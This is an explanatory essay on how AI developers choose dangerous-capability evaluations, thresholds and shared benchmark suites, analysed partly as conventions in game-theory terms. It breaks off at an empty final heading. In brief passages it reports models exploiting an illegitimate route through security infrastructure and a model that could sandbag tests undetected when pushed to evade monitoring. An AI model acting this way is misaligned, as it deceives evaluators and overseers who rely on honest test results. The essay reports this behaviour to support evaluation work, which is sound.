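# How shared dangerous-capability evaluation suites are chosen and what they leave unmeasured

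## Capability tests, thresholds and suites

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause large-scale harm. AI developers run these evaluations on their most capable models before release, and often during training, and use the results to decide what protections a model needs. METR, a non-profit that builds tests of how well models work on their own, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers these policies covered most often were biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. Some companies also watch for models that could copy themselves between servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

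Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do most of this testing on their own models. Specialist groups like METR write tests and sometimes run them. Governments have set up testing institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is now called CAISSI, according to October 2026 reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes up its members' methods. Competing developers already use some of the same tests, and industry bodies and governments are trying to turn these shared tests into standards.

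### Origins of the practice

In 2023 METR introduced the idea that developers should state in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they would do if they found them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. These policies, called safety frameworks, are published commitments that link capability levels to safeguards.

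A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the underlying idea as an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Part of the appeal was political, because people who disagreed about whether catastrophic AI risks were close could still agree on what to do if a particular ability appeared. Developers whose models lacked it would face little burden.

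At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks if they had not already done so. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies also agreed, in the most extreme circumstances, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

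Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its framework in February 2026, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its own. OpenAI's April 2025 version is still convenient to learn from because it contains the whole line of reasoning in one document, and because OpenAI was still applying that version's definition of the most serious cyber capabilities in September 2026.

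### From a threat model to a safeguard

The reasoning starts with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and by what route. One threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns attackers outside any government who have only a basic technical background and want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

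A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold the model back. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology when it can give untrained people "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what they could have had from the tools available in 2021. The threshold describes a real-world outcome, an untrained person getting materially closer to a weapon, which no laboratory can safely or legally test in full.

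So testers use a substitute task, called a proxy, to assess the real-world ability, called the target. In its biology tests, OpenAI asks the model for sensitive information about five stages of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Some questions are about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Testers score the model's answers and compare the score with a pass mark, which they use to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI sets its pass marks for automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds".

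Setting the threshold is one of the hardest steps. One solution, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), is to use the performance of human experts, such as virologists with doctorates, as the reference. If a novice working with the model still does far worse than the experts, assessors can conclude that lack of expertise is still a barrier for the novice. The Forum acknowledges that this assumes the danger begins only near expert level.

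A model can reach the pass mark without crossing the threshold. At OpenAI, the scores go into a report to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them along with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects its recommendation. If the model is found to be High for biology, the company must have working protections against misuse before release and must secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. If a model crosses the higher Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and a halt to further development until it has specified safeguards of a sufficient standard.

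A mistake early in this sequence affects every later step. Suppose the experts wrongly believe that novices get stuck on ideation, or thinking up a biological threat, and the testers build their tasks around that. A model could then fail every task and still give substantial help with laboratory work that nobody tested. The Forum uses ideation as its example of how a test can target the wrong obstacle.

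### Methods of testing

Benchmarks are the cheapest type of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models with one another and over time. Most benchmarks run automatically. In red-teaming, people (usually experts) act as attackers and try to get whatever harmful help they can from the model, so the results depend more on who does the testing.

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance compared with other resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives a typical design in which one group works with the model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt steps from a protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results. Such a study tests dangerous capability more directly than a written quiz does,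 but it is so slow and expensive that the Forum doubts whether developers can run one for every model. Automated benchmarks, by comparison, take days.

No single test covers a whole threat model, so developers combine several into a suite. They publish safety test results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a biology suite that included a trial of the model's help with acquiring bioweapons, expert red-teaming, long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, and a test of evading the screening of DNA synthesis orders. The suite also included tests from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research.

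Scores from any of these methods depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on a weapons quiz even if it knows the answers, so testers often use a version that seldom refuses. They may also give it the strongest settings, tools such as internet access, software that lets it work through a problem in steps, and sometimes further training on the subject. How far they should go depends on the attacker in the threat model, since a criminal with a stolen copy of the weights can modify the model in ways an ordinary customer cannot. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after release.

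### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Developers run three kinds of tests whose results are easy to confuse. Capability tests measure what a model could do for a determined user. Safeguard tests check whether the model's protections hold under attack. Propensity tests examine what the model tends to do unasked, for example whether it breaks a rule to finish a task.

OpenAI tested the capabilities, safeguards and behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The capability evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) consisted of software attacks that the model carried out in testing. To test the safeguards, OpenAI measured how often the model refused forbidden cyber requests that came with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past its refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To study behaviour, OpenAI gave the models very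 hard hacking exercises and left open a tempting but illegitimate route through the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried that route in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra tried it in none.

Astra is thus the more capable attacker of the two, but it also behaved better on these tests. A high refusal rate does not protect against someone who steals the weights and trains the refusals away, and good conduct in a simulation does not reduce the underlying skill. Safety frameworks mostly base their thresholds on capability. Tests of refusal and conduct matter most after a model reaches a threshold, when the developer has to show that its protections are good enough.

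### Ruling out and ruling in

For years, capability tests mostly served to show that a model was not dangerous. To show this, testers choose a task easier than the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about growing viruses cannot guide a beginner through growing one. If the score stays low after testers have tried hard to get good answers, they can rule out the capability without testing anything close to a weapon. Developers can also compare models, which takes less work. If a new model consistently scores below an older one that the developer already judged safe, the new one probably needs no special protection either.

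Passing an easy test does not show that a model is dangerous. A model that does well on textbook questions may still fail to work out, from a beginner's confused description, why a culture has died. Even with good advice, the beginner may be unable to follow it or to get the materials. Many harmless models will pass an easy test, so a pass does little to identify the dangerous ones.

Failing a quiz can be stronger evidence than passing it, as an invented example shows. Suppose testers put the chance that a model has the dangerous capability at 20 per cent. A model with the capability would pass the quiz 95 times in 100, and a model without it would pass 60 times in 100. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops to about 3 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28 per cent. Weak elicitation makes a failure weaker evidence that the capability is absent,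 because dangerous models then fail more often. Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. That result doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted.

By 2025 the leading models were doing well on the proxies, which weakened the argument that they were safe. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The threshold was significant help to people with basic scientific training in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had found the model clearly better than an earlier one on some of the proxy tasks but had not shown that it crossed the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan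 of Anthropic said that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Anthropic kept open the option of relaxing the protections if later tests came out well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

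There is thus a wide range of uncertainty between "ruled out" and "ruled in", and how a developer responds to it is a policy choice. The cautious choice is to add safeguards. But a developer can also decide that the model has not reached the threshold. Anthropic did this in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 and its threshold for automated AI research, while conceding that it had become difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached it.

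To show that a model has a dangerous capability, testers need tasks much closer to that capability. Astra is the clearest public case. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August 2026 OpenAI could say only that it was unable to rule out the Critical level for cyber attack. One of the two ways a model can reach that level is by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and building working attacks on them, without human help. Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. The score did little to settle whether Astra had reached the Critical level, partly because known flaws are an easier problem and partly because the answers might have been in its training data.

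OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It escaped the browser's sandbox to run commands on the host machine, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. On 1 September OpenAI declared the Critical threshold met. This evidence is far stronger than any quiz score, since the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. However, the definition requires "many" critical systems, and the expert-led work OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system, so someone still had to judge whether the result would generalize to other systems.

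## What developers' test suites have in common

OpenAI built its set of 20 browser flaws to settle a question about one model. Most testing is less individual, and a developer releasing a new model usually reports at least a few scores on tests that its competitors also run. It is harder to say how much developers share overall, because they may have in common the kinds of danger they test for, the wording of their thresholds, their test questions, their testing procedure, or the form in which they publish results. They can agree on one of these and differ on another. For example, two companies can both worry about bioweapons but set different thresholds, or run the same questions under such different conditions that nobody can compare the scores.

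### The dangers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, lists the tests each company had reported by early June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tested their models for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyber attack and for automating AI research. xAI reported biology, chemistry and cyber tests but none on AI research. The Institute found no reported tests in any of these areas for the latest models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

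A developer can also use a safety test only to show how capable its model is. Anthropic uses CyberGym, a benchmark built on flaws in real open-source software, to judge how dangerous a model is. The Chinese company Z.ai published a CyberGym score of 43.2 per cent for its GLM-5 model as a sign of capability, with no risk assessment alongside it.

Companies that test for the same danger may look for different kinds of evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research because the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress and the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic also ran task-based benchmarks but did not use them in the decision. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 by its modest gains on internal research and engineering benchmarks. Google DeepMind relied on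 five of the seven machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, leaving out the other two because they need internet access.

### The wording of thresholds

The companies agree most closely on biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares the wording that six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) used in May 2025. The Forum found only "slight variations" on one core threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have.

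Some differences in how developers word their thresholds could change a verdict. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools are publicly available. A model that helps a novice far more than a 2021 search engine would, but no more than the free models already in circulation, could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's. The developers also consider different attackers. Anthropic's has a basic science education, Google DeepMind's has few resources, and Meta's is a small cell of low or moderate skill. Amazon and Meta also require that the attacker be able to carry out the work reliably or consistently.

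All six companies qualify the help as "significant", "material", "meaningful" or similar, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that nobody has settled what these words mean. Developers therefore have to judge for themselves how much help is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness in twelve companies' frameworks, which it scored against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many of the thresholds used subjective terms such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

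Cyber thresholds vary too. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model, whose weights anyone can download. Meta tested it against two cyber outcomes. One is a fully automated break-in, from start to finish, at a well-defended corporate network. The other is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. OpenAI's Critical level also involves unknown flaws in well-defended systems, but it doesn't require the model to exploit them before defenders can find and patch them.

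The companies' biology thresholds are hard to interpret from outside. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, and Meta judged its Muse Spark model "high risk" before safeguards. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and applied its stricter protections. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below both its threshold and its lower alert threshold, which serves as a warning, because the model still failed to give novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages. The verdicts alone don't show whether Gemini was less capable than the other models or Google required more before calling a model dangerous.

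### The tests

Four benchmarks appear often in developers' test suites. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be misused, with 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and a further set on cyber security. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research and has separate parts for tasks such as finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) and working with DNA sequences (SeqQA). The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work with viruses, written and reviewed by virologists. Cybench is a public set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text.

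In its Code World Model report, Meta sorts its biology and chemistry tests into three tiers. The public tier includes WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench, and BioLP-Bench, which also tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The middle tier, which includes the VCT, holds private tests of "dual-use" skills, which serve legitimate research but could also serve an attacker. The top tier holds private tests that map directly to harmful agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

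Meta worked with outside experts on two of the top-tier tests. For one of them, the BioProtocol Proxy, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones and wrote 60 full protocols for acquiring, producing and scaling up the low-risk organisms. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions drawn from these protocols. The model has to predict or correct a sequence of steps, or spot a missing one.

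Reflection AI, the newest company in the comparison, describes its first open-weight model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The table's entries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI follow the Future of Life Institute's lists. The xAI entry is based on a November 2025 model card, and the Google DeepMind entry is based partly on a report for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

| Developer and model | Named benchmarks | Private or in-house tests beside them |
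|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | VCT, Cybench, CyberGym | Long virology tasks, evasion of DNA-synthesis screening, biological sequence design, attacks on the Firefox browser, AI-research tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 350 virology questions from SecureBio, ProtocolQA (LAB-Bench), CVE-Bench, MLE-Bench | Tacit-knowledge questions from Gryphon Scientific, TroubleshootingBench, hacking challenges, Cyber Range, VulnLMP, Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A |
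| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT, LAB-Bench, RE-Bench | Open-ended questions on weapons, two versions of a "key skills" cyber benchmark |
| Meta, Code World Model | WMDP, LAB-Bench, BioLP-Bench, VCT, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Cybench | BioKnowledge Proxy, BioProtocol Proxy, 12 software-exploitation challenges, 10 selected Hack The Box machines |
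| xAI, Grok 4.1 | WMDP, VCT, Cybench | None listed |
| Reflection AI, Beam (biology only) | VCT, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology, ABC-Bench, BioTIER | Planning trial with 20 novices |

The VCT is the most common test, appearing in five of the six rows. Its maker, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also made OpenAI's virology questions. Cybench and parts of LAB-Bench each appear three times, and WMDP appears twice. The suites overlap least on AI research, where the only shared test in the Institute's lists is MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI used it, and Meta used it for its Muse Spark model.

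The most widely shared test is one that Meta classes as private, and the public cannot read most of its questions. Much of the overlap in biology comes from a single supplier, SecureBio. Of the six biology benchmarks that Reflection AI ran on Beam, at least five are SecureBio's work, and SecureBio supplied the human comparison score for the sixth. If SecureBio has misjudged what makes virology hard for a novice, the mistake affects every developer that relies on its tests.

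The tests in the private column come closest to the dangerous activity itself, and they also have the least in common across companies. Meta's stand-in organisms, Anthropic's Firefox attacks and OpenAI's VulnLMP (an open-ended search for flaws in widely used software) each appear under that name in only one row.

Developers that use the same benchmark may also run different questions. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions with short written answers, and Meta's has 82 multiple-choice questions. For VCT, Meta ran 101 text-only questions, while Reflection AI ran 107 from a version released in July 2026 and left out the other 172 because they need images.

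### The same benchmark under different conditions

Meta and Anthropic both report results on Cybench. Meta's Code World Model solved 25 per cent of the challenges, and the Future of Life Institute reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96 per cent. The two companies got these figures in different ways.

Meta used all 40 challenges. It gave the model ten attempts at each, with 15 minutes per attempt and only basic command-line and programming tools, and it counted a challenge as solved if any one of the ten attempts succeeded. Evaluators call this measure pass@10. Anthropic used 35 of the challenges, and the Institute gives its 96 per cent as pass@1, the average success rate on single attempts. (The Institute also lists pass@10 as Anthropic's method for Cybench, so even this is not quite certain.)

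The gap between pass@1 and pass@10 can be large. If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each challenge on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 20 per cent. The chance that it fails all ten attempts is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11 per cent, so its pass@10 is about 89 per cent. Two companies could therefore correctly report 20 and 89 per cent for the same model on the same questions.

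In the actual comparison, the difference in method favours Meta's model, so correcting for it would not change the ranking. The Code World Model solved 10 of 40 challenges with ten attempts at each, so its average single-attempt score was between 2.5 and 25 per cent. Opus 4.7's score left out five challenges, but even if it had failed all five, it would have scored 84 per cent on the full set. The time limit probably had little effect on the Code World Model's score, since Meta observed that successful attempts usually finished well within 15 minutes, but the sparse tools may have held the model back.

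A reader can therefore conclude that Opus 4.7 is much better at these challenges. The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody has run the two models under the same conditions. If the scores had been 60 and 70 per cent, the same differences in method could easily have reversed the order.

Smaller choices also move scores. Meta tried six system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the questions, on part of its biology suite. On the VCT the Code World Model's score ranged from 20.2 to 24.0 per cent depending on the prompt. Human experts had scored 22 per cent, so the choice of prompt was enough to put the model on either side of them. (The sampling error, about six points each way in the main results, was larger still.)

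The answer format matters more. For its 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI had the model pick a single correct answer to each VCT question, and o3 scored 59 per cent, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires picking every correct statement and no wrong ones. There o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35, an improvement the easier format had hidden. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to argue that developers should say when they depart from a benchmark's standard method.

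Developers also differ in how much they do to draw out a model's capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their tests on versions with refusals removed or reduced. Meta did not retrain the Code World Model to refuse less, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is optimistic for a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, and Meta acknowledges that a fuller test of offensive cyber skills would include such retraining.

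### What developers compare a score with

A developer needs a baseline to judge its model's scores. Meta compared the Code World Model with three open models from 2025 (Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b). Under the same conditions, the three models solved between 17.5 and 27.5 per cent of the Cybench challenges, and at least one of them did better than Meta's model on nearly all the biology and chemistry tests. Meta concluded that releasing the model would add little to the existing risk, and rated it "moderate". The scores were not comparable with Anthropic's, but Meta's comparison did not require them to be.

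Reflection AI reasoned in the same way about Beam, a much stronger model. Beam scored 52 per cent on the VCT, compared with 21.1 per cent for human experts. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider a priority, all 13 open models tested beat the expert reference score of 31 per cent, and Beam scored highest at 61 per cent. Reflection nevertheless rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which it defines as no material change in the threat compared with similar open-weight models. It gave Beam the same rating for chemical weapons, cyber attack and loss of control.

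This approach has a sensible rationale, since withholding a model protects nobody if an attacker can already download a dozen others of about the same ability. But each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could take the field past a level of danger that no company would have accepted in a single jump. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem and gives it as a reason for a fixed baseline year, although it adds that a fixed year may prove too rigid as the world changes. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Beam's scores would be much harder to dismiss if they were judged against what a novice could find in 2021 or 2023.

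Reflection AI also ran an uplift study with 20 people who had no background in science or technology and no education beyond undergraduate level. Ten worked with a pre-launch version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with only the assigned model for help. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators and gave credit for how far each plan got through the sequence of stages.

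The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Nearly all the difference came from one person in the Kimi group, who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero.

Reflection takes this as slight evidence that Beam is the safer of the two, but notes that the result is not statistically significant. It also concludes that neither model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon, which the study is too weak to support. One non-zero score among ten people is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The study also lacked a control group with only web search, which a typical uplift study includes. Because Reflection only compared one model with the other, its result is evidence about whether Beam gives novices more help than Kimi K3, but says little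 about whether either model helps them at all.

### The form of reporting

Outsiders can notice problems like these only if developers publish enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a report should contain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They began with chemical and biological benchmarks, partly because developers seem to agree more about thresholds in those areas than in most others.

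STREAM is a checklist of 28 criteria. At most 23 apply to any one test, because the requirements depend on whether people or a model grade the test and whether it has a human comparison score. Under STREAM, the developer should explain which threat the test is relevant to and what result would rule the capability in or out, and give an example question. It should describe the number and type of questions, the grading, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation. It should also report the uncertainty in the scores and how human experts did, and explain how the results led to its conclusion and what evidence would have changed that conclusion. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

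McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not that of the tests. A company could meet every criterion with a poor benchmark, and two companies could meet them all with tests that have nothing in common.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, which all predate the standard, because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of them scored the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies for comment.

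Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were partly or fully met for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met for at least one. The counts for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI partly or fully met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

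For the VCT, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it was performing at expert level. Reed and colleagues note that their comparison is flawed because the experts had taken the VCT in the harder format.

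None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave an example question, described its elicitation in full or said concretely what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most for comparing developers, because a low score may reflect either a weak model or a weak effort to get good answers from it.

Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues accept that other people could score some of the criteria differently. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and covers more companies, but its seven experts graded risk assessment as a whole, including outside testing and uplift trials. They gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. These grades do not show whether the specific gaps of 2025 have closed.

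Some newer reports partly fill these gaps. Meta published the system prompts and settings it used for the Code World Model, which is much of the elicitation detail that was missing in 2025. Reflection AI gives the number of questions and runs for its biology benchmarks, explains how it scored them, and gives the date of the release it used for each one except ABC-Bench. Readers can tell from these details that Meta's 101 virology questions and Reflection's 107 come from different versions of the VCT, so the scores of 23.8 per cent for the Code World Model and 52 per cent for Beam are not quite results on the same test.

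## Agreement on tests as a convention among competitors

The five developers that report results on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compete with one another. Each may have judged it the best test available, but they may also run it partly because the others do, just as people drive on the right because everyone else does. If so, the shared test is a convention. Philosophers and economists have worked out what makes something a convention and when one is likely to last.

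### Lewis's definition

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of conventions in his book *Convention* (1969). He used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. He started with coordination problems, in which everyone gains if they settle on one of several ways to act together. Two friends who want to have dinner together and like two restaurants equally have a coordination problem. For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem that keeps coming up.

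The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition in full. A regularity in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention if it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone follows it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow it.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone follow it, as long as all the others, or all but one, do.
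5. Some incompatible regularity exists that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, as long as all the others, or all but one, did.

Driving on the right in the United States meets all five conditions. Drivers keep right and expect others to, and they would all rather agree on a side than disagree. When nearly everyone keeps right, each driver wants the last one to keep right too. Driving on the left would have worked as well. Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

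In a Nash equilibrium, game theory's basic idea of a stable outcome, nobody can gain by changing only their own action. Lewis's condition 4 also requires that people want the others to keep to the arrangement.

Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions and suggested that a practice could be more or less conventional. Other philosophers have questioned several of his conditions. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional. By the same reasoning, a test engineer who runs the usual benchmark without knowing of any other would still be following a convention.

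### Habits, contracts and sanctions

A shared practice is a convention only if each developer follows it because the others do. If developers test for bioweapons because each is separately worried about bioweapons, they share a habit, much as everyone eats and sleeps regardless of what others do. The two can look the same from outside. To tell them apart, we can ask what a developer would do if all the others switched to something else.

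A contract is an explicit exchange of promises, but a convention can exist without one. David Hume, whose work Lewis built on, described two men in a rowing boat who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything. An explicit agreement can still start a convention by making one option stand out. Once it is established, people keep to it because they want to do what the others are doing.

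A rule backed by sanctions gives people a reason to obey that doesn't depend on what others do. A developer that publishes its thresholds because California's Senate Bill 53 requires it would have to do so even if no rival did. Lewis expected people to reproach or distrust anyone who broke a convention, but he did not think a convention needed this to survive. Margaret Gilbert objects that he leaves out something essential, because conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. In her example, a social circle may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few people still send them.

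### Benchmarks as conventions

One common definition of a benchmark includes agreement among researchers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, define a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents some task or ability and is "picked up by a community of researchers as a shared framework". By this definition, a set of questions with a scoring rule becomes a benchmark only when enough people use it. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, use the same wording. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) softens it slightly by adding that a community "typically" chooses the benchmark.

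A score is more useful when competitors report scores on the same test. Raji and colleagues cite face recognition, where the US government's FERET programme introduced a common database of images in the 1990s. Before that, few developers had reported results on a common database, so nobody could make informed comparisons between their algorithms. Developers who want such comparisons have the preference that Lewis's condition 4 describes. Condition 5 also plausibly holds for the VCT, since another set of virology questions of similar quality could have served the same purpose.

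Wide use alone does not prove that a test is a convention. A developer that runs the VCT because it trusts the virologists who wrote it would continue if every rival stopped. Developers can also make comparisons without their rivals' cooperation if the rivals' models are open. For its Code World Model, Meta itself ran three other companies' open models on Cybench, so the comparison did not depend on those companies having used the test. The lists of tests in system cards show that developers' choices overlap, but not whether any developer would follow its competitors to a different test.

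### Choosing a suite

Suppose that developer A has a suite, X, and developer B has another, Y, and each has to decide which to run on its next model. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first and B's second. The numbers are invented.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses X | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both developers use suite X, neither gains by switching alone, since A would drop from 3 to 0 and B from 2 to 1. If both use Y, A would drop from 2 to 1 and B from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable. Each developer also wants the other to keep using the shared suite, so either suite could become a convention. If they use different suites, nobody can compare their scores. They still get 1 each if they keep their own suites, because neither has to change, but they get nothing if they swap.

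A and B disagree about which suite to share. A gets 3 under X and 2 under Y, and B gets the reverse. A developer might favour its own suite because its staff know it and have built software around it, or because its models look good on it. This fits Lewis's condition 3 only loosely, since A and B agree on the worst outcomes but rank the best two in opposite order. Game theorists call this an impure coordination problem.

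The developers can't work out which suite to use by reasoning alone. A does better with X unless it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to use Y, and B does better with Y unless it thinks A is more than 75 per cent likely to use X. Two stubborn developers can easily end up with different suites. The game also has an equilibrium in which each chooses at random, using its preferred suite three times in four. They then fail to match in 10 cases out of 16 and average 1.5 each, less than the 2 that either would have got by accepting the other's suite.

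They would do better to toss a coin and both follow the result, which would give each an average of 2.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to explain the game theorist Robert Aumann's idea of correlated equilibrium, in which players tie their choices to a signal they can all see. Competitors choosing among several suites could get much the same result by adopting one company's biology tests and another's cyber tests.

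A could also move first by publicly committing to X, because B's best reply would then be to use X too. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared this kind of market leadership with a committee in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). In their model, firms that negotiate in a committee before committing take longer but are more likely to agree, and they do better overall even with the delay. In AI testing, bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could act as the committee. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Farrell and Saloner also showed that firms can stay with an old standard they would all like to leave, because none is sure the others would follow. Developers could keep using an outdated suite for the same reason.

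### Choosing how strictly to test

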